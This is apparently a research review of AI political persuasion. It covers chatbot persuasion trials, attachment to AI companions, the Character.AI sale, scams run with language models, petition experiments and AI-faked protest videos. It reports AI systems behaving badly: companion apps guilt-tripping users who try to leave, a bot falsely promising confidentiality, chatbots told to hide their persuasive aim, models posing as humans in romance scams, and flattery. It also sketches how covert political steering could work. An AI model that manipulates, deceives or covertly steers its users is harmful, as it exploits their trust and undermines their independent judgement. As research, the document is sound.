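Researchers who found large effects partly agree. The *Science* study, as quoted by Velez and colleagues, calls attention a "critical bottleneck" because it is unclear whether people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey.

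People may also resent a chatbot's attempt to persuade them. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) had 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain read about being approached by a campaign. The campaign used either a human or a chatbot, and its aim was either to inform or to persuade. People considered the chatbot less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom to form opinions, and they thought less of the organisation behind it. They reacted in much the same way to open persuasion. But the chatbot did not clearly reduce their willingness to take part in either country. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI campaigning could damage a party's reputation than that voters would refuse to talk.

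Tadepalli goes further than Simon and argues that if AI were superhuman at persuasion in real life, its effects should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. This is a good argument against dramatic effects, such as a chatbot converting a large part of the electorate in a month, but a weak one against small effects. With a randomised experiment and 2,566 survey responses, Velez and colleagues only just detected an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, which nobody would have noticed without a control group.

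Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that chatbots out-persuade professionals in the real world, but is less certain, because researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch also counts building relationships and capturing attention as persuasion. A chatbot that was good at these could address the bottleneck of getting an audience, but experiments that supply the audience cannot measure this.

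The basic income experiment also offers limited reassurance because it covered only one issue. The team expects even smaller effects on a more polarised issue, but a company could slant thousands of answers slightly left or right on many issues, although that would give auditors more to find. Outsiders could try something similar by publishing material for chatbots to find in web searches, and politicians are already trying to change what chatbots say about them. Users would encounter this kind of slant when they asked about the subject, as in the social media pilot, where hidden persuasion worked better.

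The experiment also used models with no special training in persuasion. In the *Science* study, post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive. The same improvement here would raise the stealth effect from 0.034 to about 0.05, which is still small. Training could matter more if it taught a model to steer a conversation towards a subject without seeming to, but nobody has tested that.

Rising use is a better reason to doubt that the effect will stay small. The experiment paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which may be more than many would have had otherwise, so for now it probably overstates how often a chatbot has a chance to persuade someone. That will change if people rely on chatbots for more of their news and decisions, as they already did on Election Day. Persuaders outside the AI companies will still have to buy an audience, but a company that owns a popular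 chatbot will get more political questions from its users every year.

Longer use might also make people more receptive. Participants had used the chatbot for only about four weeks before it began to argue with them, whereas many people have used theirs for years. Participants who trusted the chatbot beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations, and those who did not moved by 0.021, but that difference could be due to chance. Eight weeks of advice about work and travel also may not create the trust people place in a chatbot they regard as a friend.

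## What could an artificial companion do that a stranger's message cannot?

People who use an artificial companion open the app themselves, often every day, and may tell it things they tell nobody else. Whoever controls the companion does not have to buy their attention, already has a record of their worries, and may also have their trust. A companion could therefore raise both the share of people exposed to a message and the share who accept it.

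Replika, Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz are among the most popular companion apps, but many people also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT as companions.

### How a relationship could become influence

Suppose a man starts talking to a companion every evening after his divorce, and it becomes familiar. The app stores what he says, so the companion can ask the next day how the meeting with his lawyer went, and he tells it more. According to *Tailored to you* by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), psychologists have argued since the 1970s that human relationships grow in this way, as people share more subjects and more intimate ones. The conversations cheer him up, so he keeps coming back. After a few months he would miss the companion if it disappeared, which gives him a reason to stay when it starts making remarks about immigration that he would not accept from a stranger.

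Researchers have tested most of these steps, but no published trial has measured the last, whether a companion can change its user's political opinions. The argument that companions are dangerous in this way therefore rests on evidence that people become attached to chatbots, confide in them and take their advice.

### How many people have a companion

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, the most common rating of the relationship's quality was medium. Almost half of Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

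Adults use companions too. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 people chosen to match the British adult population. A third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Many more people used general chatbots for this than specialised companion apps.

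In a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, most of the young people with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

### What regular use does to people

Kirk and colleagues also ran the most thorough trial of attachment. Their 2,028 participants talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team controlled the chatbot's friendliness with a steering vector, a set of numbers they added to the model's internal calculations to make it warmer or subtracted to make it colder. The cold versions were formal and distant, while the warm ones joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences that a program cannot have.

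On a 0–100 scale, people felt about 10 points more understood by the warm versions than by the cold ones, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. They also relied on the warm versions more and felt more comfortable sharing personal information, but each difference was less than 3 points. Moderate warmth produced the strongest attachment, while the warmest version put people off. By the team's measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway to the most effective level of warmth.

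Participants initially found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but only 4 points more after twenty conversations. But their sadness at parting grew, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the team considers a sign of dependency. Warmth accounts for only a small part of this, producing one extra case for every 23 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

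Kirk and colleagues found that, over the month of conversations, warm chatbots had no detectable effect on loneliness, social connection or emotional health compared with cold ones. Other work by De Freitas found that companions can relieve loneliness. In Gallup's survey, people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but lonely people may be more likely to look for an AI friend.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined whether people's attachment to a chatbot depends on how much it knows about them. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot kept nothing from earlier conversations. For the second, it received summaries of them, and for the third, it had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire.

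In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, told it more and became more willing to take its advice. Neither memory nor the profile made closeness grow faster. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so some of these increases could come from people getting used to the study itself.

After the first conversation, people were less willing to take advice from either personalised chatbot than from the ordinary one, perhaps because the personalisation seemed presumptuous. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so the instructions to personalise its replies may have caused the problem. Later, people shared an average of 3.3 personal details with the chatbot with memory and 3.0 with the ordinary one, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

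At the end of the week, the team tested whether people had become too trusting by having the AI suggest unusual uses for a household object. Those who had used the chatbot with memory accepted more of the plausible suggestions than the ordinary group did, perhaps because five days of familiarity had made them more cooperative. They accepted no more of the impossible suggestions.

More worryingly, people who had used the ordinary chatbot or the one with memory became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. If longer use has the same effect, a companion could reduce its users' contact with the people most likely to correct it.

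These trials weaken the part of the argument about companions that relies on private information, which had much less effect than regular contact and a warm manner. This is consistent with the small gains from tailoring political messages. A chatbot may not need to know its user, since Kirk and colleagues found that people considered the warm versions more personalised even when those versions had no memory of earlier conversations.

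### Appeals to users who want to leave

Companion apps already use emotion to influence what people do. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion answered with an emotional appeal. Sometimes it tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, and sometimes it hinted at a secret or a new photograph.

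The team then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults. The most effective increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves.

This is good evidence that a companion can keep someone talking a little longer, but weak evidence that it can change their beliefs, because a person who stays to type an irritated reply has not agreed with anything. Still, the apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their owners profit when people stay. Companies that tolerate emotional pressure for this purpose might also tolerate it for others.

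### What a political trial would have to show

Two studies come close to testing political persuasion by a companion. One is the eight-week basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, but it used a general assistant chatbot rather than a companion.

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy debates with their chatbot for the month. They report results on attachment, health and beliefs about AI, but not on changes in political opinion. Personal conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points more than political ones, so a companion might lose some of its influence if it switched from discussing a user's divorce to discussing tax policy.

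The warm chatbots did change one belief, raising people's belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points compared with the cold ones. A single conversation had no such effect. A month of friendly talk can therefore change an opinion without an explicit argument. But this result may not carry over to political opinions such as whether taxes are too high, because a chatbot's expressions of feeling are apparent evidence only about AI consciousness.

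A proper test would give some people a companion for several months and others a new chatbot on the last day. Both would then make the same political argument. The difference in how much the two groups changed their views would be the effect of the relationship.

### When the company steers its users

The company that runs a companion could instruct it to favour a party or a policy. The chatbot in the basic income experiment had to wait for a natural opening, but a companion might not, because friends bring up subjects of their own. It could mention something "it had read" and seem less strange than a spreadsheet assistant that did the same.

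The size of the company's audience would still limit the effect. If 4% of 10 million voters used a companion daily, as 4% of British adults did, that would be 400,000 voters. To overturn a lead of one percentage point, a company that served all of them would have to win over about one in four of those who supported the leader. In practice, several companies share these users, and many young users cannot vote.

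The company would also risk its income, because a companion that argues about politics is less pleasant to talk to and paying users might quit. An owner who valued influence more than profit might accept the loss, so it matters who can acquire these services.

### When somebody buys the companion

Control of a companion service can change quickly. Character.AI was once one of the largest, with more than 20 million monthly active users according to a lawsuit the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) filed in January. The company applied for bankruptcy protection on 12 October and offered its assets for sale, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

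One bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed in Delaware on 13 November. The next day, Character.AI made it the opening bidder for the app and its data, and tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a judge made the company reveal that the money came from Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. State attorneys general said the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

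Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists the brand, the apps and the AI models among the assets the buyer will receive. Adults' accounts and chat histories will also move, so that these users can continue their conversations without interruption, but under-18s' accounts and chat histories will not. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

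At that price, the buyer pays about $1.70 for each adult account in the United States, including the brand and software. In advertising tests by Chen and colleagues, getting one person to exchange a few messages with a political chatbot cost at least $2.64. Many of the accounts are probably inactive, but buying an existing audience can be cheaper than recruiting a new one.

There is no sign that this buyer has political aims. Character.AI says the buyer will continue to operate the platform, and denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. The danger is that people decide whether to trust a service when they join, and its owner can change afterwards. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist made a promise it had no power to keep: "Anything you share here stays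 just between you and me." Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions on the use of the data, but Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract included none of them.

An intruder could try to take control of a companion instead of buying it. Changing what it says to millions of people would be hard to hide for long, because users know its usual manner well. Stealing chat histories would be easier to hide, and would show the intruder whom each user trusts and what they fear. On services such as Character.AI, which offer millions of characters made by users, an outsider could, without buying or breaking into anything, publish an appealing character with strong political views and wait for people to choose it.

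### Fake friends and lovers

An operator can also pose as a human friend or lover on a dating site or social network. Criminals already do this on a large scale in romance-baiting scams, building a relationship over weeks or months and then persuading the victim to invest in a fake scheme. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them victims of human trafficking, and five people whom scammers had targeted.

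The scams begin with mass messages, often written as if sent to a wrong number. Workers then pick out people who seem rich and lonely enough and message them daily for weeks, drawing on shared interests and an invented life story. Once a victim trusts them, a senior colleague takes over and brings up money. In one operation in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust. Nearly all of that work is written conversation, and the gangs have begun using language models for some of it.

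To find out how well AI could replace these workers, Gressel and colleagues told 22 people that they would spend a week chatting with two strangers. One was a human operator and the other was a language model posing as a person. Participants trusted the model more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% who complied with the human's. That difference is about six people, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a language model could clearly keep up a false friendship for a week. Three widely used safety filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations, because most of the messages looked like ordinary kindness.

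Fraudsters can spend weeks on one person because a victim may lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. One vote is worth far less, so no campaign could pay people to do the same work. With AI, talking to one voter on thirty evenings would cost $1.50 in computing, at the price of five cents per conversation in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Longer conversations would cost more, and the operator would still need to find people who answer messages from strangers.

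Romance scams also succeed by being selective. The gangs contact huge numbers of people and drop most of them, which works when a few victims bring in all the money. An election campaign would instead need a small effect on a great many people. Fake relationships are better suited to an operation that needs help from a few people than to one that needs a million votes. Fraud victims also make a decision that seems to benefit them, whereas a political convert has to give up an opinion and gets nothing obvious in return.

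### Why a companion might persuade less than expected

Users may leave when they sense an agenda. In the last experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the emotional appeals that kept people talking also made them feel manipulated, and left them more inclined to quit the app and more likely to complain about it to others. These effects were strongest when the language was needy or coercive. In the basic income experiment, users of the persuasive chatbot were also less willing to keep using it. Suspicion may also make an argument less effective. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand found that a chatbot was less persuasive when participants had first read a general warning.

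These participants had little to lose by leaving, but someone who has talked to the same companion for two years would lose a relationship. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reported reactions that resembled grief. Attachment might therefore make people tolerate a slant they had noticed. But the episode also shows that devoted users quickly notice when a company changes their companion, so they would probably notice if it suddenly started talking about politics.

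At least four in five users of AI companions also have a close human friend. In Gallup's survey, 93% of young people had at least one strong friendship in person, and even if all the rest used a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of users. Friends can contradict a companion if politics comes up. Users without such friends are probably easier to influence, but there are too few of them to swing a national vote by themselves.

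A companion's relationship with its user may make it harder to change his mind. De Freitas and colleagues note that chatbots tend to flatter people and repeat their beliefs back to them, because companies train models on what users prefer. Part of a companion's appeal is that it rarely disagrees. If it began to argue against its user's politics, it would risk losing the trust it gained by agreeing with him. It could much more easily encourage a user who already agreed with a position to hold it more firmly or act on it.

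## Can AI messages bring people to act and to protest?

Most persuasion experiments ask people what they think but don't test whether they will act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign real petitions and donate to the organisations behind them.

### From a conversation to a signature

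The team randomly assigned each participant one of eight petitions, on topics such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the protection of trees. A chatbot, which was instructed to hide its aim, then talked with the participant for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign. People in the control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling. The team counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation.

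The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026).

Actions that took more money or effort seem to have changed less, although the units are hard to compare. In the first study, the conversation led participants to give the organisation only about eight pence more of the bonus they had earned. They could also raise money for it by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and the conversation added 2.3 clicks. The increase in clicks was no longer statistically significant when the team left out a petition on child poverty.

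The second study compared eight strategies:

| Strategy | What the chatbot did | Increase in signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| **Combination** | Chose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| **Implementation intentions** | Helped the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| **Commitment escalation** | Led from shared values to an explicit promise | 20.6 |
| **Emotional activation** | Appealed to empathy and outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
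| **Identity labelling** | Described the person as someone who acts on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| **Anticipated regret** | Asked how it would feel to have done nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| **Evidence of impact** | Explained what individual actions achieve | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| **Facts about the issue** | Gave evidence and expert findings | 16.2 |

The choice of strategy made little difference. Instructing the model to give facts about the issue was the least effective of the eight strategies in the second study, but it still raised signing by more than it had in the first, when the increase was about 12 points. More than half of the improvement between the studies therefore came without any change of strategy. The second study used newer models and partly different petitions, and either could explain that part of the improvement.

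### Why changing minds and getting action are different

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the chatbots that changed opinions most collected the most signatures, and found no evidence that they did. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, so they don't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were more likely to sign. They are also very imprecise. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one.

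The results for factual arguments are better evidence that opinion and action depend on different things. In the first study, instructing chatbots to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. The chatbots people said they had learned most from were also the best at changing opinions, but they were no better at getting signatures. Facts seem to change opinions, but someone who already agrees that child poverty is a scandal probably needs a reason to act today more than another statistic.

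This fits what the team found when they split participants by their earlier views. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who had. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the team checked that the pattern was not simply due to supporters having no room left to move on the opinion scale.

Protest turnout depends far more on existing supporters than on converts. If 300,000 people in a city back a cause and 1% of them march, 3,000 people turn out. Winning over another 30,000 residents would be an extraordinary achievement, but at the same rate it would add only 300 marchers. Raising the rate among existing supporters from 1% to 2% would add 3,000.

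### From a petition to the street

People can sign a petition at home in a minute, but marching takes an afternoon, and in some countries they can lose their job or freedom for it. A signature also counts for something even if few others sign, whereas people who join a small protest may regret it when they face riot police. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fairly easy actions, and that people outside a paid survey may not spend seven minutes talking to a chatbot.

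People who aren't paid to listen are hard to persuade even to sign a petition. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added an AI tool that could draft a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access ten weeks before users in Australia, which allowed Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) to compare the countries in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. Petitions, typically 110 words long, became about 55 words longer and used a more varied vocabulary. Raters judged the petitions written with access to the tool better written and more persuasive.

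But the share of petitions that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.55 to 7.74), from a baseline of only about 28%. The tool didn't lead people to write more petitions either. The share may have fallen because the petitions became more alike, so each stood out less. Corpus and colleagues studied fixed text from an early model, and fixed text can't answer a reader's doubts as a chatbot can. But a petition's author also has to find readers, and better prose evidently did not help with that.

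### How a false crowd could produce a real one

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how a crowd can depend on what people believe about one another. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must take part before they join. A few committed activists have a threshold of zero, while a cautious parent might wait until several hundred people are in the square.

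Suppose a town has 100 sympathisers. Ten will protest whatever happens, 20 will join once they see 25 people there, and the other 70 will join once they see 30. Without outside intervention, only the first ten protest, because the others all need to see at least 25 people there.

Now suppose a fake video makes it look as if 25 people are in the square. The 20 join, bringing the real crowd to 30, which is enough for the remaining 70 to join too. The video overstated the crowd by 15 people and brought out 90 real protesters. Exposing it afterwards makes no difference, because the real crowd now exceeds everyone's threshold.

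With slightly different thresholds, the same trick fails. If the 20 want to see 40 people and the 70 want to see 60, a fake video of 40 brings out only the 20. They find 30 people in the square, themselves included, and go home. A fake video creates a lasting crowd only if the real turnout meets the thresholds of the people who came.

Granovetter's main point was that two groups with almost the same average willingness to act can behave completely differently. This makes the model a poor guide for an operator, who can't know a town's thresholds in advance. It also means that repeated failures don't guarantee that the next attempt will fail.

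People may not always behave as they do in the model. In an experiment published in 2019, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students in Hong Kong how many of their fellow students planned to join a pro-democracy march. Those who learned more planned to go than they had thought became less likely to go, perhaps because they felt the march would succeed without them. A fake crowd could therefore keep some sympathisers at home.

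AI-generated videos of protests are already common online. Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) describes many such videos on TikTok in September. In November, Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026) examined another, of people marching with British and English flags. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reports that a video of a crowd chanting "Deport" in the English town of Gosport was also fake, although its caption labelled it as AI-generated and real anti-immigration protests had taken place there.

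The people who make such videos may not care whether anyone protests. In *AI-generated protesters passed off as real Australians*, Summers traced clips of angry Australians to spam accounts on Facebook that used controversial subjects to attract engagement. The number of shares also doesn't show how many people will attend a protest. To work as the threshold model describes, a video has to reach nearby sympathisers while they can still decide to go. A clip of an undated march that people in other countries share for a week does not do that, though it may give them a false idea of how popular a cause is.

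### Rival rallies in Houston

The best-known case of a foreign operator getting people to protest in the United States predates language models. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, used its Facebook page "Heart of Texas" to call a rally outside an Islamic centre in Houston against the "Islamification" of Texas. Another of its pages, "United Muslims of America", called a rally in support of the centre at the same place and time. Senator Richard Burr told a Senate hearing in 2017 that promoting the two events had cost about $200.

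Around a dozen people came to the first rally and several dozen to the second, and they shouted at each other across the street. "Heart of Texas" eventually had about 250,000 followers, so its call brought out roughly one in 20,000 of them. But it had invited people to bring guns, and one frightened person with a gun could have turned the shouting match into a national crisis.

The agency probably did not need to change anyone's mind. It gave people who already held strong views a time and a place to gather, which sympathisers often lack. A chatbot could also have replied individually to people who hesitated, and the petition experiments suggest that this would have helped somewhat. But the operators in 2016 managed without one, relying mainly on a page that people already followed.

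### An AI-made video during an air strike

PRISONBREAK, a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X, urged Iranians to revolt during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) investigated the network for Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and describe it in *We Say You Want a Revolution*.

On 23 June Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Iranian authorities said that 80 people died. The network was posting before the bombing had finished:

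| Time in Tehran | What happened |
|---|---|
| **11:17** | The strikes begin, according to Human Rights Watch |
| **11:52** | One of the network's accounts reports an explosion at the prison |
| **12:05** | Another account posts an AI-generated video of a bomb hitting the entrance |
| **12:06** | Somebody outside the network posts the first apparently genuine video of the damage that the investigators could find |
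| **12:18** | The strikes end |
| **12:36** | The network begins telling people to go to the prison and free the inmates, and assures them that the area is safe |

International news outlets republished the fake video as real before BBC Persian identified it as fabricated. But almost all the posts calling on people to go to the prison got hardly any views. The exception was a post with a professionally edited video, which had 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes.

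Even the larger numbers are hard to interpret. The network posted in online communities that already opposed the Iranian government, and it may have paid for promotion. Iran also blocks X, so users there need special software to read it. An unknown share of the viewers were probably Iranians abroad, who could not have gone to the prison.

Fittarelli and colleagues conclude that the network failed to bring people to Evin. That afternoon, Iranian security forces took control of the area and moved the prisoners elsewhere. Few people would trust a stranger who said it was safe to walk towards a building that had been bombed 18 minutes earlier, so this was an extreme test.

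In the days before, the network had asked for something much easier. It urged people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight every evening, and its videos of people supposedly doing so got between 20,000 and 60,000 views each. But balcony shouting was already an established form of protest in Iran, and some of the videos were copies of ones that unrelated accounts had posted up to six days earlier. The operators had cropped them and claimed to have filmed them in their own neighbourhoods. If the original videos were genuine, some Iranians were shouting before the network asked them to, and its posts may not have led anyone else to join in.

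The investigators think an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the network, though they could not prove it. Their main evidence is how quickly the posts followed the strikes. They concede that a skilled team could perhaps have made the 12:05 video in the 48 minutes after the first bomb fell, but they think it was more likely prepared in advance. They consider American involvement less likely but possible, and involvement by any other government improbable.

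Activity on the PRISONBREAK network rose at about 10:30 and fell after 18:30 Tehran time, and at least three quarters of the posts came from X's desktop site rather than a phone. That looks like an office with regular hours. AI made the videos, but people, not an AI swarm, probably ran the accounts.

### The French riots of October 2026

In France, foreign operators found a protest already under way. Secondary school pupils had been blocking their schools since mid-September 2026 to demand more money for education. University students joined them, followed by people angry about the cost of living, and on 17 October the demonstrations turned into riots.

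Social media did contribute to the disorder. RTL's *Ce n'est que le premier jour de la révolution* (2026) reports that French intelligence services played down the danger beforehand, partly because they found it hard to tell real calls to protest from false leads online. False calls can therefore matter even if nobody acts on them, because the police have to guess which calls to prepare for.

A covert Russian network then exploited the riots by spreading videos that imitated Western news outlets and falsely claimed that migrants had raped protesters or that terrorist attacks were imminent, according to The Straits Times' *Covert Russian network exploited French riots on social media, EU report says* (2026). France's foreign ministry also found accounts linked to Israel and to Donald Trump's MAGA movement spreading hostile stories about the unrest. But i24NEWS's *Russian network, Israeli and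 MAGA-linked accounts amplified anti-immigration narratives during French unrest* (2026) reports that neither the EU nor the French assessment found evidence that foreigners had started the protests. Euronews' *Foreign actors exploited Europe’s riots, did not start them* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in October.

Much of the distortion was in languages other than French. Alliance4Europe, an organisation that works against disinformation, analysed posts about the unrest from 11 to 18 October. Saillofest (2026), in *Comment des acteurs étrangers ont attisé la colère autour des manifestations*, reports that only 3% of the French posts blamed migrants or Islam, compared with almost 19% of the English ones. Posts in English are less suited to bringing French teenagers onto the streets than to persuading Americans and Britons that immigration harms a country. The organisation's later *EU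 Unrest Report* (2026) accordingly describes protests that were "retold abroad".

### What holds such efforts back

People usually go to risky protests with someone they know. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied volunteers who had been accepted for Freedom Summer, the dangerous campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi in 1964. Those who went and those who withdrew had similar opinions about civil rights, but those who went belonged to more political organisations and were more likely to have close friends who were also going.

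An AI persona could imitate part of this by joining a neighbourhood group and encouraging each member separately. But it can't give anyone a lift or wait at the station, and the other members will eventually notice that it never turns up. An operator can pay local people to do these things, and the Russian plans for Africa that OpenAI described included local agents. Hiring them makes the operation more expensive and easier to discover.

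Trust is a related obstacle. Of the 53 accounts in PRISONBREAK, 30 had profile pictures that partly or completely hid the face. Anonymity is normal for Iranian dissidents, so the pictures alone would not have exposed the accounts as fake. But a hidden face also gave a reader in Tehran no reason to risk his life on the claim that the area was safe. A chatbot that someone has confided in for a year might have more influence, though nobody has tested whether it could persuade its user to join a demonstration.

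Repression raises everybody's threshold for joining a protest. If the police arrest the first ten people to arrive, the next 20 will want a much larger crowd before they join. A government can also use the same tools as its opponents, for instance to post fake calls that send protesters to the wrong square, or to one where the police are waiting. After a few fake calls, sympathisers may ignore real ones as well. AI-generated messages could therefore make protest harder to organise, particularly for movements without trusted leaders or meeting places.

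These obstacles are weaker where people are already angry and well connected to one another. There, a false report that the police have killed someone might be enough to start a riot, though the existing anger and connections would still explain most of what followed.

### When real protesters are called fake

Operators prefer causes that already have supporters, because amplifying a real movement is much easier than inventing one. Almost any large protest will therefore attract fake accounts, and their presence is weak evidence of whether the protest is genuine. In August 2026, X removed accounts that were posting against AI data centres. TechRadar reported that the accounts had been amplifying legitimate posts by American citizens. Those citizens opposed data centres before any bot repeated their posts, but a company that wants to build a data centre can now describe its critics as part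 of a Chinese campaign.

French student protesters faced this kind of accusation when social media users claimed that their movement was a front for a coordinated foreign influence operation, citing a Fox News investigation as proof. The French fact-checking site Les Surligneurs found in *Les manifestations en France ont-elles été pilotées par des acteurs étrangers ?* (2026) that the investigation was about how foreign media had exploited events in France. It did not show that anyone abroad had organised the protests. As Les Surligneurs points out, the accusation discredits both the movement and its demands, which concern the state of the students' schools.

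President Emmanuel Macron saw no direct foreign interference in the riots, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Krise in Frankreich*, but he told reporters on 21 October that AI-generated images were showing events that had never happened in France. Popular AI (2026), in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, objects that he never identified the images, so nobody could check the claim. He was right that fakes existed. *Le Monde* had described apparently AI-generated pictures, including one of an elderly couple whom rioters had supposedly stripped. But a vague warning also casts doubt on the genuine footage of violence and looting, of which there was plenty.

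The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this problem the "liar's dividend" in 2019. As convincing fakes become more common, it becomes easier to dismiss a real recording as fake. A police force accused of beating a protester could just suggest that the video might be AI-generated and wait for attention to move on, without producing any false evidence.

The consequences are worse under a government that imprisons its critics. In August 2025 PRISONBREAK shared an AI-generated music video in which three well-known Iranian singers appeared to call for revolution. All three live in Iran and had already been in prison for supporting the 2022 and 2023 protests. A court had sentenced one of them to death, but the sentence was overturned. The video had only 466 views when Citizen Lab checked, so it is very unlikely to have inspired an uprising. But it gave the authorities a pretext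 to treat the three men, and the real movement they had supported, as part of a foreign plot.

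## Could false warnings spread by AI make a population flee?

False warnings have made thousands of people flee, but humans wrote and spread those warnings. AI-made warnings have stopped trains and drawn millions of views, but there is no documented case of one emptying a town.

### The flight from Bangalore

In August 2012, as many as 30,000 people from Assam and other north-eastern states left the Indian city of Bangalore by train within three days. The month before, fighting in Assam between the Bodo people and Muslim settlers had killed more than 70 people. Text messages, written and spread without language models, then warned that Muslims in Bangalore would take revenge on north-easterners at the festival of Eid. Police knew of no attacks on north-easterners in the city. According to DW, about 240,000 of them lived there, so as many as one in eight fled. TIME reported that another 1,500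 people were camping in the railway station, waiting to leave.

Police received 4,000 calls in 48 hours from north-easterners and their relatives asking whether the threat was real. But the police could not prove that an attack predicted for the weekend would not happen, and parents were asking their children to come home.

Sources disagree about how far the messages caused the flight. In *Security of NE People* (2012), India's Ministry of Home Affairs told parliament that false messages and doctored pictures had triggered it. Shah's *Social media, SMS are not why NE students left Bangalore* (2012) rejected that explanation. Outlook's *Exodus 2012* put more blame on politicians trying to polarise the city before an election, and on police and intelligence failures. These accounts are compatible. The messages gave people a date and a reason to leave, but they would probably have had little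 effect without the killings in Assam.

### Hoaxes that moved few people

On 11 September 2014, residents of St. Mary Parish in Louisiana received text messages falsely warning of a toxic leak at the Columbian Chemicals plant. Dozens of Twitter accounts posing as ordinary Americans sent hundreds of posts about it, many of them to journalists and politicians. The journalist Adrian Chen told Alabama Public Radio (2015) that the operators had also made a fake CNN page and a video in which the Islamic State claimed responsibility. Chen's reporting linked the hoax, which was made without AI, to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm.

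The parish's emergency director, Duval Arthur, contacted the plant and confirmed within about an hour that nothing had leaked, according to St. Mary Now's *Organization in Russia indictments was linked to 2014 St. Mary alert hoax*. Neither account mentions anyone fleeing. A false report of an explosion at a named factory is easy to disprove, unlike a warning that an attack might happen at the weekend.

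The forged evacuation notices that reached the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv in April 2024 were much more plausible. Russian troops were massing 30 km away, and the notices carried the emergency service's logo and a map of escape routes. They told residents to leave by 22 April, before the enemy surrounded them. A Reuters report in Kyiv Post doesn't mention AI. Few people left, and about 1.3 million stayed.

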